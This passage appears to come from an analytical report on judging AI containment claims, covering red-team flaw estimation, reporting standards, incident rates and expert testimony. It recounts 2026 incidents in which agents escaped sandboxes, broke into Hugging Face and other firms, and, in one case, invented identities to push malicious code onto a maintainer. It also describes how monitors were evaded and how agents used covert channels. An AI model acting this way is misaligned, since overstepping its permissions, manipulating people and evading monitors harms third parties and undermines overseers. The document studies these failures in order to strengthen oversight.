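A company with two red teams can estimate how many flaws both have missed, without planting any. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Since it found 10, there should be about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain.

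Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the reasoning as

*n*₁/*N* ≈ *n*₁₂/*n*₂,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches, *n*₁₂ is the number that appear in both and *N* is the total. In security the result goes by the name of the Lincoln index. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a version in which a code review team finds flaws, leaves them unfixed, and waits to see whether the quality assurance team finds them again.

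The estimate of 4 unfound flaws is shaky even if the method's assumptions hold. If the teams had found 5 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 unfound. The assumptions also rarely hold. The formula requires every flaw to be equally easy to find, and the two teams to find them independently, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) assumes for a pair of inspectors.

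Some real flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose the cluster has 40 flaws, of which 10 are easy and 30 are hard, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team would find 11 flaws, 6.7 of which the other team would also find. The formula would then give a total of about 18 instead of 40. Both teams find mostly the same easy flaws, so their lists overlap heavily and the search looks nearly complete.

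Flaws that neither team could find make the error worse, because they affect none of the three counts. If both teams examined the software and neither examined the hardware, the cluster could have any number of hardware flaws and the estimate would still be 20. Two teams of agents built on the same model are especially likely to share blind spots, so the company would do better to pair a team of agents with a team of people, or with agents from another developer. The teams should also not divide the cluster between them, since that would shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high.

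*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) rejects the idea that the number is manageably small. Drawing on the theory of computing, Spring finds no reason to doubt that undiscovered flaws are "essentially unlimited in practice". He recommends that organisations focus on distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks, while still following good engineering practice to reduce the number of flaws.

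If Spring is right, the 4 unfound flaws are only those that teams like these two could find with a similar effort. That number would still be useful, because the company is worried about one searcher, checkpoint 12, with a limited number of sessions. But it means the company should not conclude from any red-team result that no way out exists. At best it can conclude that finding one would take more skill or effort than the run will supply.

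The rate at which a search turns up new things also helps to show how complete the search is. *STADS* (2018) applies this idea to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and looks for failures. The paper treats each new program behaviour as a biologist would treat a new species. If the fuzzer has found no flaw and the next input is very unlikely to reveal anything new, the tester has good evidence that the program has no flaw the fuzzer could detect. The method can also estimate how many more inputs the tester needs for a given degree of confidence. It suits a fuzzer better than a red team, whose members learn as they go and may change their approach halfway through.

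### A practice without a defined standard

"Red-teaming" can mean an afternoon of trying odd prompts or a month-long attack on a company's infrastructure. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed cases from the AI industry and the research literature and found significant questions about what red-teaming meant and what role it could play in regulation. They accepted that it could be valuable but argued that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verged on "security theater". They also proposed a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

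Some later work concerns what red teams should attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the threat model that guides Microsoft's red team, and favours imitating real attacks on complete systems over testing a model alone. It concedes that many questions about how to red-team remain open. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most efforts still focus narrowly on technical flaws in models, and that red-teaming should be a broader exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution is suitable. This criticism matters for containment because a team that spends its time getting a chatbot to say forbidden things may never test the network perimeter.

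Developers have also begun to formalise the procedure. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a campaign as a series of choices about its scope, who is on the team, which models they can access and what format their final report takes. By October 2026 OpenAI had made red-teaming with large amounts of computing power part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). A company can follow such a procedure and still not know whether its red team had a 30% or a 70% chance of success. Readers can estimate that chance only from what the team's report discloses.

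| Item | What the report should state | Why it affects the weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether the team had the source code, the settings and an account inside the cluster | A team that starts with inside knowledge is more likely to find an existing way out |
| Skill | Who or what attacked, and their results on planted flaws or known weak environments | This is the most direct evidence for *d* |
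| Budget | Working days, computing power and number of attempts | A short search misses routes that take a long time to find |
| Scope | Which layers and services the team attacked, and which it had to leave alone | A failure is no evidence about anything outside the scope |
| Stopping rule | What ended the search, and whether there were other campaigns | A company could hire five teams and publish only the report that found nothing |
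| Independence | Who paid the team, who could edit the report, and whether the team had seen earlier findings | An interested party may not look hard or report everything |
| Fixes | What the team found, what engineers fixed, and who retested it | The team attacked the unrepaired version, but the claim is about the repaired one |

Developers can give red teams extensive access. When AISI looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it non-public prototypes, versions of models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning of the models that act as safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that AISI could test the remaining parts one at a time. If a team with that much help failed to break the safeguards, it would be much stronger evidence that they work than if the same team had failed from outside.

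Independence is harder to arrange. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that evaluate AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11, 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. These terms do little harm to the result because the evaluators found flaws, but readers would have had much more reason to worry about what OpenAI could remove if the summary had reported none.

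For the last row of the table, *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) proposes remediation coverage, the number of flaws fixed divided by the number identified. If the company's two teams found 16 flaws and engineers fixed 14, coverage is 88%, and the company is about to start its run with 2 known flaws that it has decided to accept. It should add these to the estimated 4 undiscovered flaws because, as *After Cheap Discovery* points out, a known, unfixed flaw leaves a system exactly as exposed as an undiscovered one. The flaws must be counted at a fixed moment. Where there is no release date, the paper suggests counting them when a person signs an approval, which for the company is when it decides to start the run.

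### OpenAI's attack on its own training environment

In October 2026 OpenAI published the results of a very large red-teaming exercise to test its containment. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had removed many of the connections between its research systems and the internet. According to Business Standard, it kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company also paused part of its training for two weeks while it "hardened and red-teamed" its research environments. On September 20, a model in training nevertheless reached the internet through a badly configured service. OpenAI paused its frontier training again and had teams of agents look for other weaknesses.

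The agents ran on OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking skills. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* names one of them as GPT-6 Astra Cyber, then unreleased. The agents attacked isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure and had the company's source code and configuration details, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI gave them the goals described earlier, such as reaching an outside server.

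The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens. If each of the running example's 10,000 sessions used 2 million tokens, the whole run would use 20 billion. OpenAI therefore used at least ten times as many tokens on attacks as the company's agents would use for all their work.

The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that OpenAI had kept connected, and these gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines by combining several previously unknown flaws. In one experiment, agents in separate virtual machines exchanged secrets through shared hardware, the kind of channel Lampson worried about in 1973. According to Clubic, OpenAI says most of the hidden channels its agents found are slow and hard to exploit.

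OpenAI also reported a failed attack. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, the company says its agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is much weaker than saying they found no route, because there could still be routes that are hard to use or that would set off an alert. In the running example, an agent that used either kind would have committed a breach. The statement also relies on the monitors, and METR and Redwood had found a way around an earlier version of them that summer.

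OpenAI fixed many of the flaws, further tightened its network restrictions, notified the vendors of the affected products, and resumed training on October 1. Diario TI notes that this account is the company's own and not an independent audit. Public records of vulnerabilities and fixes do support part of it.

### Whether the flaws count for or against the boundary

A critic could say these findings prove that OpenAI's earlier boundary was unsound. Almost every connected service had a flaw, so any argument that relied on those services being secure was wrong, whether or not a model ever exploited a flaw. The exercise also makes the August red-teaming look less reassuring. That team may have missed the weakness that the model used in September or never examined that service, or somebody may have changed the settings afterwards. In any of these cases, it would have been a mistake to treat the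 August work as strong evidence of containment.

OpenAI's defenders could reply that red teams exist to find flaws. The flaws were there before the exercise, and engineers have now repaired many of them. The results also show that the team was capable, which could not have been shown by a search that found nothing.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different versions of the boundary. A decision about the next training run should depend on how many flaws are left in the repaired version. Suppose a team that finds 70% of flaws searches two clusters and finds 21 in the first and 7 in the second. The first cluster probably had about 30 flaws and the second about 10. After engineers fix everything the team found, about 9 flaws remain in the first cluster and 3 in the second. The first cluster is much safer than it was before the search, but it is still more dangerous than the second,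 even though its engineers have fixed three times as many flaws.

Repairing the flaws makes the system safer, but a long list of them is also evidence about the services that nobody has yet attacked. Before the exercise, an outsider might have assumed that a well-funded developer had secured most of its connected services. That assumption now looks wrong, and confidence in the untested services should fall too, because the same people probably configured them using similar products.

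According to Diario TI, citing the news site Interesting Engineering, the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. This is mildly encouraging, for the reason *STADS* gives. It suggests that these agents were running out of flaws they could find, though OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today. The slowdown is better evidence about a run with a similarly skilled model than about a run with a stronger successor.

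The flaws are concentrated in the connected services, which is also a reason to remove connections outright, as the company in the running example could. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Clubic, observes that cutting every connection at OpenAI would practically require research teams to move into the data centres.

### What a retest would have to show

The easiest retest is to repeat the attacks that worked before. Business Today reported that OpenAI did something similar for its monitoring when it replayed the Hugging Face break-in. The repair has failed if an old attack still works. Even if the attack no longer works, engineers may have blocked only that exact version, so the team should also try variations.

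The repaired software must also be running in the cluster. One flaw that OpenAI's exercise uncovered was in Brotli, a compression library that many other programs include. Diario TI reports that Brotli's developers corrected the underlying cause in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, but didn't release a repaired version until October 21. A company running the latest release in September would still have had the flaw. *After Cheap Discovery* separates the flaws a vendor has fixed from the share an operator has patched in the systems it runs.

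These checks cover only known flaws. To learn about the others, the company needs a new team that has not seen the first team's list, with at least the same access and budget, to attack the whole repaired boundary. In the invented cluster with about 9 flaws left, a second team that also finds 70% should report about 6. If it reports 20, either the first team was much worse than the company believed or the repairs introduced new flaws. A report of none would also be suspicious, because a team with an independent 70% chance of finding each of 9 flaws would almost never miss them all. Either the first team found more than 70% of the flaws, or the remaining ones are of a kind that neither team can find. Planting new flaws in the repaired copy would at least show whether the second team was searching competently.

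Someone other than the developer should confirm the result. According to CNA, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified this. Until someone does, the evidence that the attacks succeeded is stronger than the evidence that the patches work.

The company should decide before the retest what result would stop the run, because afterwards it will be tempted to call any remaining flaw minor. OpenAI plans to keep model training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not describe those safeguards. A workable rule for the running example would be to postpone the run if the second team finds any way out that checkpoint 12 could plausibly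 use, and to send the repaired cluster to a third team.

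## Incidents and operating records

Besides deliberate red-team tests, developers learn about containment from incidents, in which a system escaped or exceeded its permissions during other work, and from operating records, which cover all of its sessions, including the many in which nothing went wrong. A single incident can refute a containment claim, but a record without incidents supports the claim only if somebody would have noticed a breach. In most of the cases that came to light in 2026, the organisation responsible for the agents took days or months to notice.

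### What the main cases of 2026 refute

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI's technical report describes the test environment as separate from the company's internal systems and the public internet. But the models could install software through a shared internal service, which did much the same job as the package store in the running example.

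On July 8, agents reached the internet through that service. They were trying to get the answers to their test tasks and reasoned that Hugging Face might host them. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, and announced it publicly on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on July 20, 12 days after they had reached the internet. An alert about other activity on OpenAI's systems had led its staff to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected.

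The case refutes the claim that this environment kept these models off the internet, and the weaker claim that OpenAI would catch a breach in time to protect other people's systems. METR and Redwood Research also assessed the agents' behaviour, so the public account doesn't come from OpenAI alone. METR published its investigation on the same day as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

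On July 21 OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and two days later Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems. In each test the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

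In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

The earliest of these runs dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed anything before the review, and neither had the two victims Anthropic managed to reach. The incidents refute the claim that these test environments had no internet access. They are not evidence that Claude can escape from an environment that is actually isolated, because no model had to get past a boundary.

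AISI had made a more modest claim about its own tests, relying on virtual machines only to keep the agents away from its other systems. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in late July in which seven models attacked simulated networks, in 122 runs in total. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence of actions, an agent running Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

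SC Media reports that a member of the public spotted the code and warned the maintainer while the agent was still working. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. No agent escaped its sandbox, and according to AISI none tried, so these were scope violations, not breaches. They show that a model with open internet access won't necessarily use it only to fetch tools, but they aren't evidence against the claim about the virtual machines.

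OpenAI's training breach of September 20 came after the company had begun to rebuild its defences. Its August report had listed, among other changes, technical controls to keep high-risk work off the internet. A model in training still got out through a badly configured service, so the changes had not closed every route. This time OpenAI's own monitoring was the first to detect the breach. Business Today reports that it did so within 15 minutes, while the training run was still going.

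The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI among the other companies that disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents. Kumari writes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that one of these cases, involving Meta's Muse Spark model, exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

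### Rates and their denominators

AISI's figures are the easiest to turn into a rate. Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2% (95% interval 4.5% to 14.4%). The rate varies considerably between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

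This table does not support a fair comparison of the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions. The intervals are also too narrow, because they assume independent runs and the runs affected one another. One Mythos 5 agent left its account details in public for other agents to use, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left behind.

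All 122 agents had an open connection, so the 8.2% estimates how often an agent with a hard hacking task oversteps when nothing stops it. The breach rate in the same runs was 0 out of 122, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound at about 2.5%. But no agent tried to get out, so this result provides very little evidence of how strong the virtual machines are.

Checkpoint 12 is given programming tasks and is not told to attack anything, so its rate should be far lower than AISI's 8.2%. But if the cluster had an open route to the internet and checkpoint 12 used it at a thousandth of AISI's rate, the company would still have a 56% chance of at least one breach in 10,000 sessions.

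Anthropic's figures look much more reassuring, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but they don't show how often agents cause incidents when they have a live internet connection. The total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic's July report gives no count of those that had a live connection. An agent in a sealed environment had no chance to cause an incident, so its run is no evidence of what agents do with a way out. The rate among runs with a live connection would be 1% if there were 600 of them and 10% if there were 60.

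The choice of denominator can affect an incident rate more than anything else. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which brought the number of runs involved to seven, and a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 even though Anthropic had found one more incident, because the wider search included training environments, tests unrelated to hacking and much else.

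The numerator also depends on what counts as a breach. Anthropic counted break-ins at other organisations, but the company's definition would also include a run in which Claude only opened a real website.

A breach requires a way out and an agent that takes it. The rate at which agents take a way out should be measured over runs where one was open, while the rate at which ways out exist should be measured over environments, since every run in a badly configured environment has the same flaw. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one partner, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website from the same partner's environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not four independent model failures. An estimate of how often test environments have a way out should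 probably count these five incidents as one case.

Later experiments measured the agent's role more directly. Anthropic built a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also restarted models from one point in the transcript of the AISI incident. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The experimenters chose these situations because they were dangerous, so the company can't apply the rates to ordinary sessions.

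The company can, however, ask how many of its sessions will resemble those situations. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised inside the package service, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the tasks in the running example may also have no solution. Removing them before the run, or giving the agent an approved way to give up, would lower the risk with little effort.

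### Why a clean record is weak evidence

On July 20, 2026, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no break-in during any of those 141,006 runs. By July 24 it had looked for break-ins and knew of three, all of which had already happened by July 20.

The first search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August, while assembling material for METR. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January. A later search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents and no others as severe. This is better evidence than the earlier lack of reports, because it shows that the search could find incidents of this kind. But a search with only a 47% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time.

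Suppose the company's older checkpoints have worked in the same cluster for 100,000 sessions and nobody has recorded a breach. Let *q* be the chance that a breach, if it happens, ends up in the record. The chance of a recorded breach in one session is then *pq*, where *p* is the chance of a breach, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of

*p* ≈ 3/(*nq*).

| Chance that a breach ends up in the record | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches in 10,000 sessions at that rate |
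|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 6 in 100,000 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 30 in 100,000 | 3 |
| 1% | 300 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 0% | No bound | Unknown |

If *q* is 10%, the record of 100,000 sessions provides no more evidence than 10,000 sessions under perfect observation. Anthropic's monitoring detected none of its four incidents when they happened, so a developer with similar monitoring would have no grounds to assume that *q* is high.

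A breach can also go unrecorded after someone has seen it. By May 26, agents at OpenAI had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also observed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test that were using the service to pass messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised there was no need to stop the test.

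On July 5, after the agents had sent the service so much traffic that it failed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, removed the shared credentials from new work and reported the flaw to the vendor. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents had internet access again the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

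So *q* is the product of several probabilities. If a monitor flags 80% of breaches, staff recognise half of those as breaches, and half of the recognised ones reach whoever keeps the record, then *q* is 20%. A better monitor can raise only the first of these numbers, and a large volume of data lowers the other two. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that its evaluations generated so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. They also said that the system for models under evaluation was not monitored by default.

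Poor detection also distorts the record of incidents across the field. Anthropic began its search in response to OpenAI's announcement and found incidents dating back to April, and later found one from January. Part of the apparent wave of incidents in the summer of 2026 therefore came from increased searching. AISI has since begun searching its own records, and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none or may not have searched, and a reviewer should find out which before counting the lack of disclosures in its favor.

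### Bad configuration or growing capability

People who agree on these facts disagree about what went wrong. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, sees the OpenAI case as an operational failure and not a result about AI capability. He objects in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Web browser designers have long assumed that attackers will eventually get through the sandbox, and build further defences behind it. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University was milder, telling IT Brew in *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that OpenAI was "maybe a little sloppy with their evals".

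OpenAI accepts that its controls needed strengthening but puts more weight on how capable its agents were. They found previously unknown flaws, shared what they learned, and combined weaknesses that looked minor individually into a way past the controls. AISI's experience partly supports this view. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why AISI was still running internet-connected hacking tests without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

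One way to decide between the two readings is to ask whether a much weaker model would have got out of the same environment. A weaker model probably would have got out of Irregular's environment, because the connection was open, the break-ins used basic techniques, and an older model had done much the same in January. It would probably have failed at OpenAI in July, because the agents had to discover new flaws. But even there, staff had found a compromised service three days before the agents reached the internet through it again. Configuration therefore explains the Irregular cases almost completely, while the Hugging Face case needs both explanations.

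Neither reading explains why the models kept going. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that it was in a simulation. It later withdrew that description. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI got a similar result with its own incident. According to The Indian Express, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

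OpenAI found a possible cause in training. Some of its agents had earned rewards for solving tasks by probing parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and the rate of such probing rose during a training run. This weakens any claim that a model will not try to escape, but has less bearing on the claim that it cannot escape.

The company needs different evidence depending on which reading is right. If bad configuration is the main problem, the next claim needs inspections and logs showing that the right settings are in force, and a good record from a properly configured cluster keeps most of its value when checkpoint 13 replaces checkpoint 12. If growing capability is the main problem, each new checkpoint makes the record less valuable, and the company needs new attacks by the strongest models it can get.

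A breach should be attributed both to the flaw and to the agent's ability to find it, because a flaw becomes a way out only when some agent can find it. Suppose a cluster has ten flaws, and checkpoint 9 can find none of them but checkpoint 12 can find two. Investigators of breaches by checkpoint 12 would correctly report configuration errors, and engineers would fix those two flaws, but the other eight would remain for a later checkpoint that might find them. In hindsight each breach would look like carelessness, even though the engineers had been equally careful throughout.

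The September breach is relevant to the 0.2 percentage points that the company allowed, after its clean test, for somebody later setting up the perimeter wrongly. OpenAI's hole turned up after weeks of hardening, and OpenAI warned in its August report that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. One case isn't enough to estimate a better figure, but the company should defend 0.2 only if it freezes the settings for the four weeks or checks them every day.

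### Whether a better sandbox would be enough

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) is a post by Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, who describes it mostly as refereeing other people's arguments. It begins with the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped through the only connection they were permitted. After the crash in July, OpenAI rebuilt the service without patching a weeks-old flaw in the underlying operating system. Similar things happened at Anthropic and Google, outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public websites, and the September breach showed that agents were still getting out.

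This record partly supports both sides. Competent engineers know how to prevent several of these failures, so a better sandbox would have helped a great deal. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such models should be tested completely disconnected from the internet.

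However, OpenAI had money, skilled staff and several warnings, and still left the holes open. An anonymous employee told TIME, in a remark that The Decoder repeats, that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Full disconnection would also block work that needs outside software, which is why OpenAI kept the package service and the company in the running example keeps its package store.

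AISI's case raises a different objection, which is that a sandbox can at most stop what nobody has permitted. AISI's sandbox worked, but an agent still tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's project, using the internet access AISI had granted. Stopping unpermitted actions is most of what the company needs for its offline cluster, but very little of what it would need to contain an agent with internet access.

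The usual response is to add safeguards that don't depend on the sandbox. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products cut their tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier level. These additions take little effort and make an agent less likely to use a way out of the sandbox, but they can't affect whether one exists. OpenAI also measured the reduction on a kind of failure it already knew about.

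### Replaying a known breach

OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face records, published in October, has the same weakness, though a failed replay would have been a very bad sign. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. It can therefore recognise at least one serious breach from its traces, which the earlier arrangements failed to do in time.

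One success tells us almost nothing about how often the monitoring would catch a breach. A monitor that caught only 5% of breaches would pass a single trial one time in 20. This trial was also easier than a random one, because OpenAI had studied the incident in detail before it finished the monitoring. The company could write a rule that detects last year's breach perfectly and detects nothing else.

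The replay also leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that raised an alert in every session would pass. If the company's monitor wrongly flagged 1% of its 10,000 sessions, staff would get 100 false alarms in four weeks, or three to four a day, and might start to dismiss alerts. People at OpenAI have already let a test continue after looking into a correct alert, the one on June 27.

Anthropic ran a similar exercise with several kinds of monitor, with uneven results. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The filters that guard against dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another new set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated,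 and the monitor judged on that basis that no real harm was occurring. Since new monitors can miss an incident their designers already know about, they can't be assumed to catch unfamiliar ones.

The September breach is better evidence than the replay because it tested the monitoring against a live model and a route that OpenAI had not anticipated. But it is a single case, and the model was already on the internet when the alert came.

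The company could test the monitor more fairly by designing it using only the OpenAI case and then running it on the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has published. This test could still overstate how well the monitor works, because a recent language model may have been trained on the transcript. Staged breaches avoid that problem, provided that the people who invent them have not seen how the monitor works and mix them into ordinary sessions, so that the company can also count false alarms.

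## Expert testimony and expert forecasts

Several numbers in the company's argument, such as the 0.8% chance of a badly set-up perimeter, rest on someone's judgement rather than on measurement. If the company can't plant flaws for its red team to find, it also has to ask someone how good the team is. Experts who disagree over whether the team had a 70% or a 30% chance of finding a way out would put the remaining probability that one exists at 17% or 32% respectively. Regulators and journalists often depend on experts even more, because they can't inspect the cluster themselves.

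### Reports, opinions and forecasts

Suppose a security engineer talks to a reviewer about the company's cluster. "I read the firewall's rules on Monday, and none of them allowed outgoing traffic" is a report of what she examined. "Checkpoint 12 couldn't get past this firewall" is an opinion she infers from those rules. "There will be no breach in the next four weeks" is a forecast.

Another engineer can check the report by reading the same rules. The opinion could be wrong even if the report is right, because it also depends on what she believes about checkpoint 12 and about undiscovered flaws in the firewall. The forecast depends on all of this and on what her colleagues do to the settings over the next month. Nobody can check it until the run is over, and one run without a breach would be poor evidence that her probability was right.

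People often combine a report and an opinion in one sentence, such as "We examined the cluster and it is secure." A reviewer should ask for much more detail about the examination before considering the opinion that the cluster is secure.

An expert's report can also be less firsthand than it sounds. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site at OpenAI, and so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. When an expert says her team went through the logs, the reviewer should find out whether people or AI agents read them, and how much of the agents' work a person checked.

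### Five questions

The value of an expert's testimony depends first on whether the expert had access to the system in question. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An expert who has used checkpoint 12 only through a chat window may know a lot about its answers but nothing about the controls meant to contain it.

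"AI expert" is too broad a description to show whether someone's expertise is in the right field. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether testers got checkpoint 12 to show the most it can do. A security engineer is better placed to judge whether the virtual machine is likely to have unknown flaws. The administrator who set up the package store may be the right person to ask whether sessions can signal to each other by slowing it down, even if she has never published a paper. Few people know all three subjects well, so the company should ask each expert only about the part she knows.

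An expert's track record consists of their earlier judgements of the same kind and a record of how they turned out. Even an expert with twenty years of experience has no track record if nobody wrote down their predictions.

The reviewer should also ask who pays the expert. Payment can make a statement less informative without making it false, because the expert might have said the same thing whatever she found. Suppose the company's own head of security would call the cluster secure in 95% of cases where it has no way out and in 80% of cases where it has one. If the starting probability of a way out is 40%, her assurance lowers it only to 36%. An outsider who would also give that assurance in 95% of the cases without a way out, but in only 20% of the cases with one, would lower it to 12%. Critics have interests too. Mother Jones' article is hostile to OpenAI, and discloses at the end that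 the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.

The last question is whether others can check the reasoning. If they can, that can make up for bad answers to the other questions. Nobody needs to trust the people who verified seL4, because anyone can run the proof through the checker again. OpenAI's published figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, are at the other extreme. OpenAI published them while proposing that safety requirements should depend on how capable a model is. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

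### How US courts screen experts

Judges regularly hear testimony from witnesses who know far more about the subject than they do. US federal courts have developed detailed standards for such testimony, starting with a case in which two families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a morning sickness drug.

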